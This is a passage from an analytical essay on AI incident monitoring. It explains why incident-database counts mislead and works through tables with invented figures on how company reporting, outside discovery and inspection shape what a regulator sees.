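For incidents that outsiders found, evidence of monitoring may be missing because journalists did not report it. A journalist covering a wrongful arrest, for example, will seldom mention whether the software's maker was tracking its performance. A low score also does not mean that a company broke the law, because the Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems has not started yet. A more informative study would first record how a random sample of companies monitor their systems, then compare how they handle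 incidents over the next few years.

The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents has the same weakness. It describes how incidents became public, and a problem that a company found and fixed quietly would not be in the database.

### Why raw counts are not rates of harm

Recorded AI incidents might rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because people use them more, or because observers report more of what they see. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations. They add that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

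Case totals from incident databases can mislead, as reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it show. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, compared with two the year before. Almost all of the 2025 cases must have come from three entries that each covered many cases, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Anyone who compared the case totals would have concluded that harm had risen more than five-thousandfold, when much of the change came from how a few entries described it.

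Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm separately from exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. If exposure is rising while harm per use is falling, they classify the trend as "mitigating", a sign that safeguards may be working. If the evidence is too poor, they leave the trend unclassified. They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias affects both years equally.

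That argument fails if people become more or less willing to report. The table shows an invented AI system whose use doubles while its harm per use stays the same. The authority's visibility drops from 53% to 24%, as it did when the invented company in the first section grew wary of the regulator.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million |
| Harmful events | 100 | 200 |
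| Events recorded | 53 | 48 |
| Events recorded per million uses | 53 | 24 |

An analyst who had only the recorded events would classify the trend as mitigating, even though the number of people harmed had doubled. To correct the mistake, the analyst would need a measure of harm that did not depend on the company's reports, such as a random sample of hospital records. Better exposure data from a cloud provider would not correct it.

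### When outside discovery helps and when it backfires

A company has more reason to report an incident if someone else is likely to expose it. The Danish letters that threatened an audit had a similar effect on taxpayers. Recipients declared more self-reported income, but the letters did not change what they declared of the income that employers and banks had also reported. Unlike taxpayers, who know what they have earned, an AI company may not know what its agents have done.

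Close surveillance might also make people less forthcoming. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied a laboratory game in which one player decided how much to give another. On average, players gave less when the recipient required a small minimum than when the recipient left them free to choose. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner later repeated the experiment four times and found smaller losses, usually too small to outweigh the gains from the minimum. Neither study concerned reporting, so they show only that people can resent control, to varying degrees.

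The effect on a regulator would depend on how much information the company was volunteering before. The table uses the invented company again, with d for detection, r for reporting and e for outside discovery.

| Invented case | d | r | e | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative company | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 53% |
| Cooperative company that comes to resent inspectors | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 44% |
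| Wary company | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 24% |
| Wary company that comes to resent inspectors | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 36% |
| Wary company facing more discovery by victims | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 47% |

With these figures, inspectors reduce visibility at the cooperative company, which had a lot of information to withdraw, and increase it at the wary one. Discovery by victims works better than inspection at the wary company because it triples e without giving engineers a reason to avoid writing things down. Real inspectors might cause less resentment, and some staff might welcome an official they could talk to.

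A regulator can use outside discoveries to estimate which kind of company it is dealing with. Suppose victims and researchers find 20 events without the company's help. If the company had already reported 10 of them, it is probably reporting about half of all events, like the cooperative company. If it had reported only 3, it is probably reporting about 15%, like the wary one. The estimate will be too high if outsiders most easily find the events that the company is most likely to report.
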